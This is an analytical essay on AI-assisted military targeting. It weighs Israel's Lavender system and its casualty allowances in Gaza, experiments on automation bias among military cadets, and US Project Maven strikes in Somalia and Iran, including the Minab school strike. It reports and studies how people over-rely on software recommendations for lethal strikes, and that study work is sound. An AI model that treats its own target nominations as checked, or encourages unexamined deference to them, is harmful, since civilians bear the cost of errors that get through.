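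It is harder for him to show what the army would have done without the software. It might have bombed fewer homes, as his account implies, or it might have dropped the requirement for an individual reason for each strike. The army did drop other restrictions when they got in the way, including the daily limit on civilians at risk. About half the targets it struck in the first five days were high-rises and public buildings, which did not depend on a list of junior militants. But officers still went through the steps of selecting targets individually even when they had stopped almost all the checking. B. still listened for a man's voice before he approved a name. This suggests that the army still needed a recorded reason for each strike.

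Anger explains some of it too. Alon, another of Goodfriend's interviewees, returned to his old intelligence base two days after the attack, and within a week had concluded that the army cared more about revenge than lasting security. He said the army wanted to bomb hundreds of targets a day and that "the simplest thing for them" was to let the machines do it. David recalled soldiers celebrating strikes that had killed women and children. But he also said that killing later became routine, and that some colleagues worked at technology jobs in Tel Aviv in the morning and in command rooms in the afternoon. Anger may have lowered the standards at first, but it is a poor explanation for strikes that had become routine work.

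A third explanation is that Hamas fought from among civilians, which made heavy civilian losses hard to avoid. This explanation is strong for strikes on tunnels, weapons stores and launchers near homes. It is weaker for strikes on junior fighters at home, because Israeli officers said they preferred to strike them there and used software to learn when they had returned. It is stronger for any who could not be found elsewhere, but the officers did not say how many there were.

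### Allowance or software

Sir David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, said in The National's *Israel's AI targeting of Gaza criticised for potential analytical errors* (2024) that "if things are going wrong, it's because human beings have the wrong rules." He also warned against jumping to conclusions, since Israel had given no outsider access to its systems.

Comparing the war with the one in 2014 gives a rough idea of how much each factor could have contributed. Goodfriend puts the death toll of the earlier war at more than 2,250. The other figures below come from the totals for deaths, days and targets in earlier sections.

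| | 2014 war | 7 October to about 10 November 2023 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths per day | 44 | 308 | 7 times |
| Targets struck per day | 103 to 122 | 429 | 3.5 to 4.2 times |
| Deaths per target struck | 0.36 to 0.43 | 0.72 | 1.7 to 2 times |

The rise in the number of targets was therefore larger than the rise in deaths per target. These figures do not separate the effect of the software from that of the allowance. The army also struck more targets because it flew more missions and drew on a bank of targets it had built up for years, and a higher allowance allows more targets to be approved. Deaths per target also depend on the bombs used and the kind of building hit. The deaths include people killed by artillery and ground troops, and the count for 2023 omits many bodies under rubble.

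For strikes on junior militants at home, the evidence points more clearly to the allowance. The army already had Lavender and the Gospel in May 2021, but according to +972 and Local Call's sources, it did not then accept civilian deaths when assassinating such men, so the software alone did not produce this kind of campaign. B.'s complaint about the lower allowance also supports this, since he was still using the same software.

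Sources disagree about earlier allowances. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the army, told the Post that in 2014 the army accepted one civilian death for a high-level militant, whereas +972's sources said it had sometimes accepted dozens for a senior commander. By both accounts, the earlier limit for a junior militant was far below 15 civilian deaths.

The raised civilian-casualty allowance probably had more influence than the Lavender software on whether the army would bomb a junior fighter's home, and the software probably had more influence on how many such homes the army could find. Each increased the effect of the other. Without Lavender, the army could have applied the higher allowance only to junior fighters it identified by hand, and it had not been tracking junior fighters. If the allowance had been zero, a list of 37,000 names would have led to few strikes on homes with families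 inside.

### Who was willing to talk

These accounts come from a small and unusual group. David and 41 other reservists had signed a letter refusing further service in the war. Two of Goodfriend's other interviewees had organised a similar refusal in 2014, so they could describe the culture of Unit 8200 but not the work of its targeting rooms in 2023. The Post spoke to more than a dozen people, some of them former commanders with old quarrels.

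Even a random sample of six officers would provide little evidence of how common a practice was. If all six described it, the share of officers who had seen it could still be as low as 61 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, since 0.61 to the sixth power is about 0.05. Officers who volunteer to talk are not a random sample, so the true share could be even lower. RUSI adds that targeting procedures probably differed across sectors and commanders in Gaza.

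Interviews are good evidence that a practice existed and of how it made sense to the people doing it. An officer who explains which boxes he had to fill in can be informative even if he isn't typical, and he may know more about the practice than the general who wrote the rule. He is less useful on why the leadership chose the policy, because he wasn't there when they decided.

Human Rights Watch could not document when and where the army used these tools, or how far it combined them with other intelligence (*Questions and Answers*, 2024). The target files could show much of this. If Schwarz is right, files from the first weeks should contain a separate reason for nearly every house and show that lawyers very rarely refused approval. If many houses had no file, or lawyers regularly rejected files, the need for legal justification explains less than he thinks.

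## What experiments show about people checking machine recommendations

Officers' testimony can't establish how many wrong names a careful reviewer would have caught, because nobody counted the ones that got through. Researchers can count missed errors in an experiment because they plant the errors themselves. Kahn and colleagues ran such an experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets seldom gave up a correct answer because an algorithm gave a different one, which is encouraging for armies that train their people well. The result applies less well to the officers in Gaza, who say they were ordered to accept the machine's answer.

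The experiment tested for two opposite mistakes. Automation bias is people's tendency to follow a machine's recommendation when their own information should have led them to reject it. Algorithm aversion is their tendency to reject a machine's recommendation in favour of their own judgement, even when there is evidence that the machine is more reliable.

Accepting a machine's output and rejecting it can both lead to deaths. In 2003, failures in the tracking and identification software of Patriot missiles contributed to two accidents that killed three people. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) partly blame an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. In 1988, the crew of an American warship, the USS Vincennes, shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian,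 but the crew rejected that identification.

### The West Point experiment

In May 2025 the director of a compulsory course in international relations emailed 529 cadets asking for volunteers for Kahn and colleagues' survey. The 236 who completed it earned a bonus of 0.1 per cent of the course's points. For comparison, the researchers took 702 people from a 2022 survey of the public in nine countries, choosing only those who had attended university and were no older than 25.

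All respondents had to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's. They compared the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail with a guide. After five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, they did ten rounds with a limit of either ten or seven seconds. The first five timed rounds were easier, and respondents could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer. In the harder rounds that followed, one of the three features could be completely hidden.

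Respondents gave a first answer and then usually received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, after which they could keep their answer or change it. In rounds without advice, the first answer stood. The researchers described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing and training. They randomized both this description and whether the advice was right.

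The main results come from the easier rounds in which the adviser was an algorithm.

| | West Point cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Trials analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Rejected correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

The difference in following wrong advice is too large to put down to chance. The difference in rejecting correct advice is not.

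### Why 3.9 per cent becomes 8.3

The percentages in the table are shares of all the trials, including those in which the advice was correct and nobody could make the mistake of following wrong advice. If half the advice was wrong, the cadets faced wrong advice in 258 trials and followed it in 20:

cadets: 20 ÷ 258 ≈ 7.8 per cent

public: 143 ÷ 796 ≈ 18.0 per cent

Kahn and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the wrong-advice trials alone, adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, knowledge of AI and attitudes to it. The model gives 8.3 per cent for the cadets (95 per cent range 4.4 to 12.1) and 18.2 per cent for the public (15.0 to 21.3). These higher figures are the better guide to how often a wrong recommendation changes someone's mind.

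The paper counts advice as followed only if the respondent switched answers, so its measure of automation bias leaves out many of the final errors. If a cadet started with the wrong answer and the algorithm confirmed it, he ended up wrong without switching, and that trial isn't counted as automation bias.

The cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right. If their first answers were as accurate in the later rounds, 23 per cent were wrong before any advice arrived, and about 31 per cent (23 + 8.3) of the wrong-advice trials would have ended in a wrong answer. An army estimating how many mistaken targets get past a reviewer needs that larger figure.

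The public got only 52 per cent of the practice rounds right, barely better than chance, although they had a guide and no time limit. Someone who is guessing has good reason to follow a well-tested adviser. Some of what the paper counts as automation bias in the public may therefore have been sensible deference that turned out badly.

The same way of counting inflates algorithm aversion. Respondents who answered correctly at first and kept that answer when the advice agreed were apparently counted as rejecting correct advice. If half the advice was right and the cadets were as accurate as in practice, they received correct advice in 258 trials and already had the right answer in 199 of them. Correct advice contradicted them in the other 59, and they kept their answer in 229 − 199 = 30 of those, or about half.

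For the public, the same calculation gives about 80 per cent, or 70 per cent if practice had raised their score to 67. These figures are rough because the practice rounds had no time limit, but they suggest that the cadets were more willing than the public to accept correct advice. Kahn and colleagues had predicted this before they found nearly equal rates of 45 per cent.

### What made the cadets different

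Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training probably helped, though they say they can't prove it. The cadets knew more about AI than the public and had fewer illusions about it. Among the public, people who thought AI was more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points, while among the cadets those who disagreed were ahead by seven points.

Yet in the model, none of knowledge of AI, trust in it or practice scores predicted who would follow wrong advice. Something else about the cadets may have mattered, such as their motivation or how West Point selects students. They were also mostly men, while the public sample was mostly women and came from nine countries.

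The two surveys were three years apart. The researchers argue that this doesn't matter because recognising an aircraft takes no knowledge of technology. They are right about the task, but by 2025 the cadets had had more opportunity to use AI tools and see them fail, which could have made them warier of an algorithm's advice.

The cadets also switched more often when the researchers described the adviser as well tested (8.5 per cent of trials) than when they described it as still in testing (4.6 per cent). The public made almost no distinction. The paper's summary tables put switching at about twice these levels in both groups, without explanation. The researchers had assigned right and wrong advice at random, so the adviser described as well tested was no more likely to be right. Kahn and colleagues nonetheless take the cadets' response to the descriptions as a sign that they knew when confidence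 was justified.

In a real targeting room, a reviewer may have only such a description of the system's testing to rely on. For Lavender, the Israeli officers had the 90 per cent figure from the army's sample. A cadet's habit of trusting a well-tested system is useful only if someone has tested the system properly and on the kind of case the reviewer is checking.

### The nine-country study

The public sample came from an earlier study by Horowitz and Kahn, who surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. They wanted to know whether people who know a little about AI trust it more than people who know nothing or a lot. They expected a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they understand.

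Horowitz and Kahn combined people's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into one score. People with the lowest score changed their answer after receiving an algorithm's advice 20 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 25 per cent at intermediate scores and fell to 16 per cent at the highest. If the pattern holds for soldiers, a short introduction to a targeting system could make them more inclined to follow its recommendations.

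The evidence for that is modest. The study counted every switch, whether the advice was right or wrong, so it measures reliance on the advice rather than error. Only 25 of 9,016 respondents got both knowledge questions fully right, so there is little data on the highest scorers. In the later comparison with West Point, knowledge of AI made no detectable difference to who followed wrong advice.

Confidence in one's own ability had a clearer effect. People who got every practice round wrong switched answers more than 25 per cent of the time after an algorithm's advice, against 18 per cent for those with a perfect practice score. A reviewer who can do the job himself is harder to sway, which makes the loss of Arabic specialists from Israeli intelligence more worrying. A technician who can't read an intercepted conversation has no answer of his own to compare with the software's.

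### When the machine is usually right

The algorithm in these experiments was right or wrong at random. Users would soon stop trusting a targeting system that performed so badly, but they have little reason to look for mistakes in one that is right nine times in ten. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

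This fits B.'s account of Lavender, in which officers checked more at first and stopped once they thought the software was usually right. It also means that better software won't necessarily let many fewer errors through. Suppose reviewers check 1,000 names. If the software is right about 80 per cent of them and reviewers catch half of the 200 errors, 100 get through. If a better version is right about 90 per cent but reviewers check less carefully and catch only a tenth of the 100 errors, 90 get through. These catch rates are invented, and the review doesn't establish that they would fall so steeply.

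Feedback could keep reviewers alert, and officers who never learn of the software's mistakes will think it more accurate than it is. But the Israeli officers said the army had stopped checking whether strikes on junior suspects had killed the right man.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, 2024) tested people who got no feedback and couldn't check their answers. In the first of two experiments, 135 people saw eight images in quick succession, each marked as showing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and they had to remember whether it had been marked as enemies or civilians. A humanlike robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. They could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

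When the robot disagreed with them, Holbrook and colleagues' participants changed their answer 58 per cent of the time, and their accuracy in those cases fell from 72 to 54 per cent. The West Point cadets changed their answer about 11 per cent of the time when wrong advice contradicted a correct first answer, if they did as well as they had in practice. The gap has several possible causes, since the robot talked and gestured and its participants weren't selected for military training. But the most relevant difference for strike approval is that the cadets could see enough of the aircraft in the easier rounds to work out the answer, while Holbrook and colleagues' participants had only a memory they already doubted.

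Someone deciding whether a man at home belongs to Hamas is usually closer to the second position. A reviewer can check a photograph of the man with a weapon if the file contains one, but if it contains only a rating and a list of phone contacts, the reviewer may learn nothing new by looking again.

### Time pressure and serving officers

In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (2025), Salatino, Prével and colleagues asked 36 cadets and officers at Belgium's Royal Military Academy to act as drone operators and decide whether to attack a group of enemies. Participants had either 4 or 15 seconds to decide, and an AI advised them in some blocks of trials but not others.

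Participants attacked in 96 per cent of the cases that posed no risk to civilians or infrastructure, in 2 per cent of those where an attack was plainly wrong, and in 60 per cent of the hard cases, where an attack could harm civilians but holding back could endanger allied troops. The researchers report no effect of time pressure or AI advice on these rates, but with only 36 participants they could easily have missed a moderate effect. They also don't report how often the AI was wrong or how many of its errors participants noticed.

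Participants felt slightly less responsible when they used AI and when they had less time. On a scale from −100 to 100, the average rating fell from 75 without AI to 69 with it, and from 73 with 15 seconds to 71 with four seconds. Participants still felt largely responsible. Feeling less responsible might make an officer check less carefully, but this experiment doesn't show that effect.

Salatino and colleagues summarise two earlier studies that give more direct evidence about errors, though neither concerned strikes. Rieger and Manzey gave people 4.5 or nine seconds to inspect X-rays of luggage. People did worse with the shorter limit, whether or not software advised them, and they agreed with many of the software's wrong recommendations. Tatasciore and Loft had people assign drones to missions with automated advice, and those given 12 seconds caught fewer of the errors in that advice than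 those given 25.

In the Belgian team's *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), cadets made similar drone decisions with advice from an AI that was either aggressive or conservative, and the advice influenced their choices in the morally difficult cases. An army that sets its software to favour attack may therefore get more attacks approved, even if every officer remains free to refuse.

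None of these studies varied the caseload. The West Point cadets made ten identifications in a survey that took a median of 12 minutes, while B. checked dozens of names a day for weeks. Fatigue and boredom probably make checking worse, but these experiments can't show by how much.

### A biased reviewer and an obedient one

Kahn and colleagues distinguish automation bias from an order to trust the machine. They attribute the fault to senior decisions, not individual bias, when an army's procedures require staff to rely on software more than its accuracy warrants. The Gaza testimony mostly describes such an order.

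If software wrongly marked 100 people as targets, and reviewers judged names as well as the cadets judged aircraft, they would approve about 31 of the 100, eight because the software had changed a reviewer's mind and 23 because the reviewer had made the same mistake. If reviewers checked only that the target was male, and 20 of the 100 were women, they would approve the other 80. Even careful and sceptical officers would approve those 80, because the procedure requires no other check.

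Fixing that requires changing the order and giving reviewers enough evidence to reach a different answer. Training against automation bias can't do it. Bias may still have influenced the decision to issue the order, if commanders relied on the 90 per cent figure more than a single sample justified. B.'s colleagues may also have been biased when they dropped their extra checks, although it is unclear how much of this was their own choice and how much came from superiors who wanted them to hurry.

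The order in which people see the evidence probably also matters. The West Point cadets and Holbrook and colleagues' participants gave their own answers before seeing the algorithm's. An officer who starts with a list of suspected militants sees the machine's answer first, so the experiments may underestimate how often he would accept it. An army could copy the experiments' procedure by asking an analyst to judge a file before revealing the rating. This would take longer, and it would only work if the file contained evidence the analyst could assess.

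### An experiment with a casualty allowance

None of the experiments described here gave participants a casualty allowance. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. For three months, 62 American military cadets worked with either a robot or a human adviser in command exercises. They then chose among five ways of dividing the deaths in an imaginary war between soldiers and civilians. Six million people would die if they saved all the civilians, and four million if they saved all the soldiers.

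When the adviser recommended the fewest total deaths, which meant sacrificing all the civilians, 30 of the 62 changed their choice. The robot and the human were about equally persuasive. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed again. Tossell and colleagues had no group that reconsidered without advice, so some cadets may have changed because they were asked again. The study still suggests that views about acceptable civilian deaths are easy to change, at least in a hypothetical exercise. But the cadets chose the number themselves, whereas a superior sets an allowance in advance.

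An experiment on civilian-casualty allowances could use serving officers who approve targets or have trained to. Each would review 100 invented files, in which the software had marked 90 people correctly and ten wrongly. Each of the ten files would contain enough evidence to reveal the mistake, such as a record that the suspect's phone had passed to his brother. An officer should reject these ten whatever his allowance.

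The researchers would vary three things at random:

- The allowance would be 0, 5 or 15 expected civilian deaths.
- The caseload would be 20 files a day for five days, or all 100 in one day.
- The review time would be at most 20 seconds or at most three minutes for each file.

This makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 groups. Every officer would review the same files with the same casualty estimates, none above 15. The researchers would mainly measure the share of the ten errors that each officer catches. They would also count the correct targets he rejects, since an officer who rejects everything would catch every error.

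An officer with an allowance of 0 can refer every risky file to the general without reading it closely. A referral should therefore count as catching a mistake only if a second officer, playing the general, finds that mistake. Counting every referral would build in the assumption that referral protects people, which is one of the things the experiment should test.

The number of officers needed is manageable. Suppose reviewers catch 60 per cent of errors under one allowance and 50 per cent under another. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent level, researchers need about

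(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) ÷ 0.1² ≈ 384

errors under each allowance. One officer's ten answers will resemble each other, which makes them less informative. With a modest correlation of 0.1 between them, the number rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, to about 730 errors, or 73 officers for each allowance. That is about 220 in all, slightly fewer than took part at West Point. Finding out whether a high allowance does more damage when time is short would take a larger sample.

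The files could also include pairs that differ only in the target's importance, such as a brigade commander and a depot guard, with eight civilian deaths expected from each strike. An allowance of 15 would let an officer approve both. If officers approved strikes on the guard as often as strikes on the commander, they would be applying the allowance instead of weighing civilian harm against military advantage. If they still rejected strikes on the guard, that would be evidence against the concern that a standing allowance replaces officers' judgment.

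If officers with the same time and caseload caught fewer errors under a higher allowance, the allowance itself would be making them careless. If only the time limit mattered, a lower allowance would still block some strikes but wouldn't help officers recognise a mistaken name. To separate obedience from bias, a second version of the experiment could order half the officers to accept the software's answer unless the target was a woman.

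Participants in an experiment would know that nobody was going to die. An army could get closer to real conditions by slipping false files into its analysts' ordinary work during an exercise. Doing this in wartime would be too dangerous, because the air force might bomb a house before anyone withdrew the false file on it.

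## What is known about AI-assisted American strikes in Somalia and Iran

Without such an experiment, the next best test would be a second war in which an army combined machine-made target lists with a fixed casualty allowance. American forces used AI to find targets in Somalia and Iran, but none of the accounts discussed here gives a fixed casualty allowance for either campaign, and the Pentagon had dropped the NCV from its doctrine in 2018. The two campaigns are therefore evidence only about speed and oversight.

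A review backed by Arab Reporters for Investigative Journalism examined 884 air operations by the United States and its coalitions in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia. It found at least 3,336 civilians killed or wounded between 2007 and May 2025, and linked the toll to the rules on who could authorise a strike and how much civilian harm was acceptable. *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia*, Axadle's summary of the review, gives no figure for the acceptable level of harm in any of the four countries.

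### What Maven does between detection and approval

Project Maven is a Pentagon programme that uses AI to find targets. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a study for the monitoring group Airwars, describes two parts. One is a set of algorithms, trained on drone video and satellite images, that detect objects such as vehicles. The other is the Maven Smart System, which combines feeds from drones, radar, satellites and text on one screen. Google worked on the programme but withdrew in 2018 after protests, and the data company Palantir replaced it.

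Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated Maven in a video that Palantir posted in March 2026. The CNN reporter Lyngaas writes in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that the software identifies possible targets and moves them into a workflow for commanders to consider. Stanley said staff used to work in eight or nine systems and move detections between them by hand. Maven therefore speeds up target nomination. Some of the time it saves did not protect anyone, because copying coordinates between screens doesn't involve checking whether the house is the right one. It is unclear how long commanders then spend on each target before deciding whether to approve it.

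Detecting a vehicle is also much easier than knowing who is in it. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), The Intercept's version of the study, describes a case from the October 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. Maven detected a vehicle that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor named Barakat told NPR that he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press. Both friends died and he lost his right arm. The US military rejected his claim. If he was telling the truth, Maven detected the vehicle correctly, but people mistook it for a threat.

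The best-known claim about Maven's speed comes from Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University, who studied the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps in 2024. She reported that about 20 people using Maven had matched the output of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The comparison does not cover how many of the targets were correct.

A rough calculation shows what a cut of that size could mean. Suppose a staff has to process 1,000 targets a day and everyone works eight hours:

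2,000 people: 16,000 hours ÷ 1,000 = 16 hours per target

20 people: 160 hours ÷ 1,000 = 9.6 minutes per target

Some of the 16 hours would have been spent on retyping and some on checks that might have caught a mistake. The claim doesn't separate the two, so it can't show whether the smaller staff skipped any useful checks.

### Somalia before and after December 2017

The United States has fought al-Shabaab, an Islamist armed group, in Somalia for well over a decade. Maven reached Baledogle, an air base there with American special forces, in December 2017, according to the journalist Katrina Manson, whose book *Project Maven* is Shabibi's main source on the programme. Airwars has recorded alleged American strikes in Somalia since 2007, so the two years before Maven's arrival could be compared with the two years after. The counts below come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian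 Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of the Intercept version. The deaths per strike and the last column are calculated from those counts.

| | Two years before | Two years after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 times |
| Strikes reported to have harmed civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | At least 1.4 times |

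Most of the extra deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the old average of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, 35 more than before. The other 19 deaths came from the higher average per strike.

That higher average may be partly due to chance. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31. If the risk of harming civilians had stayed the same, a gap at least that wide would appear more than a quarter of the time. Deaths vary even more, because one bad strike can kill a dozen people.

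The rise in the number of strikes is too large to be chance, but it has several possible causes. One is Maven, whose goals included finding more targets and speeding up the targeting cycle. Another is a change in the rules. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. It also made more use of private contractors.

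The near-certainty rule worked much like an allowance of zero, although it set a degree of confidence rather than a number of deaths. The rule was loosened while approval moved to lower levels of command, and this is the closest parallel in the Somalia record to the changes Israeli officers described in Gaza. Both changes together would probably have led to more strikes with or without Maven.

The two periods also don't fully separate the old rules from the new ones, because some of the strikes before December 2017 took place after Trump changed the rules. The War Horse describes an earlier loosening in 2016, when the Obama administration allowed strikes to protect American and African troops fighting al-Shabaab, even if the target posed no immediate threat to an American.

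Early Maven may also have been too inaccurate to explain many of the extra strikes. According to Manson's book, the first models detected objects with less than 30 per cent accuracy in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and sometimes less than 10 per cent. They may have done better in Somalia, because developers had trained them on thousands of hours of drone footage from there. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars, which suggests that the Pentagon treated the country partly as a testing ground.

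The study therefore can't separate Maven's effect from that of the new rules, and it doesn't claim to. As Shabibi notes, the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. The study's main conclusion is only that no evidence shows Maven reduced civilian harm or made targeting more accurate. That conclusion is fair, but the missing data also make it impossible to rule out a benefit. Strikes under the looser rules might have killed more people without Maven.

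Official casualty figures are of little help. The Intercept (2020) reported that Africa Command, the American headquarters for the continent, acknowledged only two civilian casualties from more than a decade of attacks, a woman and a child killed near El Buur in April 2018. But the command's internal documents recorded seven reports from the first half of 2019 alone, alleging that at least 18 civilians had been killed or wounded. The command has since revised some of its findings and admitted more harm.

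In *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (2026), DeCamp counted 106 strikes that Africa Command had acknowledged that year by 3 December, and wrote that the command had stopped publishing casualty estimates in 2025. It still reviews some allegations of civilian casualties. According to UA.News' *AFRICOM did not link Jamaame civilian deaths to US strikes*, the command confirmed strikes around the southern town of Jamaame on 14 and 15 November 2025, but found too little evidence to link them to the reported deaths of 10 to 12 civilians. It didn't disclose whether it had interviewed any witnesses. Outsiders also have difficulty determining what caused the deaths, because a monitoring network led by the UN refugee agency recorded 12 deaths over the following three days, when there was also fighting on the ground.

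### Thousands of targets in Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The Pentagon reported hitting 13,000 targets in the first weeks, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), which summarises The Atlantic's reporting. Other reports give 13,500 strikes. Both figures can be right, since a force may strike one target more than once.

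Michael Kurilla, the retired general who oversaw the bombing of Iran in 2025, said his command had built a system that could handle "over a thousand targets every 24 hours". His successor, Admiral Brad Cooper, was using it in the new war. At a thousand a day, the reported total of 13,000 targets would take 13 days. The Israeli air force averaged 537 targets a day in the first five days in Gaza. Kurilla was describing the system's capacity, and he had helped to build it, but the reported total makes his figure believable.

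Lyngaas's sources said that AI tools, including Anthropic's language model Claude, sifted satellite images, intercepted signals and other data to flag potential targets for commanders. This resembles the Israeli use of software to nominate targets. But the reporting does not show how many of the 13,000 targets AI suggested, or how many of its suggestions people rejected. A high rejection rate would be good evidence that people were using their own judgement.

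Lyngaas also writes that with more data, more people were needed to review and approve targets. A force that finds targets with a hundredth of its old staff may therefore need to move many of the others into review. The figures on speed don't make clear whether Central Command did so.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that "humans make decisions" and that AI was "not making lethal decisions". A Pentagon official told CNN that responsibility rests with the human operator and the chain of command. None of the accounts discussed here describes a strike that software launched without a person's approval. But Hegseth's assurance, like the Israeli military's, would be true whether a person's check took 20 seconds or five hours.

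### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, American missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, southern Iran. *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, an October 2026 Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, called the strike the deadliest American targeting error for children this century.

The number of dead is still uncertain. The most detailed count comes from Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman who introduced articles of impeachment against Hegseth. *اعتراف آمریکاییها به قتلعام کودکان میناب*, from the Iranian news agency Mehr News, quotes his list of 156 dead: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a school bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a teacher's unborn child.

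| Total dead | Children | Who gives the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | At least 168 | Iranian state media, cited by Lyngaas |
| More than 150 | At least 123 | Bloomberg, in The Straits Times |
| At least 156 | At least 120 pupils | Massie, in Mehr News |
| More than 170 | Not given | 72news.ru, drawing on The Atlantic |

The figure from Iranian state media is the outlier, because its count of children killed exceeds Massie's count of all people killed. It is close to the highest total death toll, so someone may have reported a count of all the dead as a count of children. Bloomberg's figure of at least 123 children seems the safest minimum.

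The Pentagon has not published its findings on the Iran school strike. In early March, a preliminary inquiry concluded that American forces had hit the school with a Tomahawk missile because of outdated target information, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids*. A fuller investigation began that month and included interviews with service members involved in the strike. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, relaying CNN, reported in July that the military had put off a separate review of the intelligence. Members of Congress called for the investigation's results that same month, according to Stewart and Ali's (2026) *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*.

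By October, officials were telling Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for several months and that Hegseth's advisers planned to hold it until after the November elections. A Pentagon official said the investigation was still going on. By late November, the Pentagon had not given the causes.

According to the leaked findings, American data still listed the site as military although satellite images had shown a school there for years, an error that several people could have caught. The pictures used for targeting were so old that they did not show a wall between the school and a neighbouring Revolutionary Guard base, according to 24sata's *Pentagon nakon izbora sprema izviješće o napadu na školu u Iranu*, a Croatian summary of American reporting. Sgourdou (2026), summarising CNN for HuffPost's Greek edition, wrote that military personnel had ignored warnings about old entries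 in the database.

AI's role in the strike on the school is less clear. In May, Lyngaas wrote that nobody yet knew whether AI had played any part. Bloomberg later reported that Pentagon investigators had found an over-reliance on AI, along with flawed intelligence and outdated imagery. This is the best evidence so far that AI contributed, but it comes from officials describing an unreleased report. "Over-reliance" could mean that the software nominated the school from the old entry, or that a person nominated it and staff assumed the software had checked the entry. Only the first would be a machine-made nomination.

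Some accounts go further than this evidence allows. Erfan (2026) blames AI in the headline, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, though the article also lists old intelligence and staff cuts. Noema's *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* observes that people were blaming AI, and Maven in particular, for the war's mistakes in general. An old database entry can lead to a deadly strike even when no AI is involved. If the Joint Chiefs' 2009 limit on the age of imagery still applied in 2026, the pictures of Minab were years too old to meet it.

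A casualty allowance would probably not have protected the school. If planners believed the building belonged to the base, they would have expected few or no civilian deaths, as in the Mosul strike of 2017.

Massie blames Hegseth for the strike on different grounds, arguing that he systematically dismantled rules of engagement meant to limit civilian deaths. The accusation comes from a political opponent, and Mehr News does not quote him on which rules he means. If the change included a higher limit on expected civilian deaths, it would matter less at Minab than in strikes where planners knew civilians were nearby.

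### Who was left to check

Central Command had a team to reduce civilian harm. According to Mehr News's summary of the Bloomberg investigation, the team did not examine the Minab site before the attack, because it had shrunk from ten people to one. Mehr has an interest in making the Americans look careless, but Erfan, an American writer who also retells Bloomberg's report, describes staff cuts too.

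If the team had tried to look at every target at Kurilla's rate of 1,000 a day, ten people working eight hours each would have had almost five minutes per target, and one person would have had 29 seconds. Targets for the first day of a war can be checked months ahead, so the team need not have worked at that pace, but over the following weeks one person could have examined only a small share of the targets.

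The cuts reached beyond Central Command. The Pentagon's inspector general issued a report in May 2026 that is public only in redacted form. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) cites it as evidence that the Trump administration had cut funding for critical civilian-protection roles across the department. Staff cuts also make the data poorer, because staff collect reports of deaths and match them with the military's record of where it dropped bombs.

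Yemen shows how much the military depends on outsiders for those reports. The United States carried out more than 1,000 strikes there over seven weeks in 2025, and Airwars documented at least 224 civilian deaths. In August 2026 the Pentagon accepted responsibility for 153 of them, in three incidents that Airwars had referred to it. The deadliest, an attack on a port in April 2025, killed 80 people. Accepting responsibility is more than most governments do, but the Pentagon did so 16 months after the port attack, when the war with Iran had already begun.

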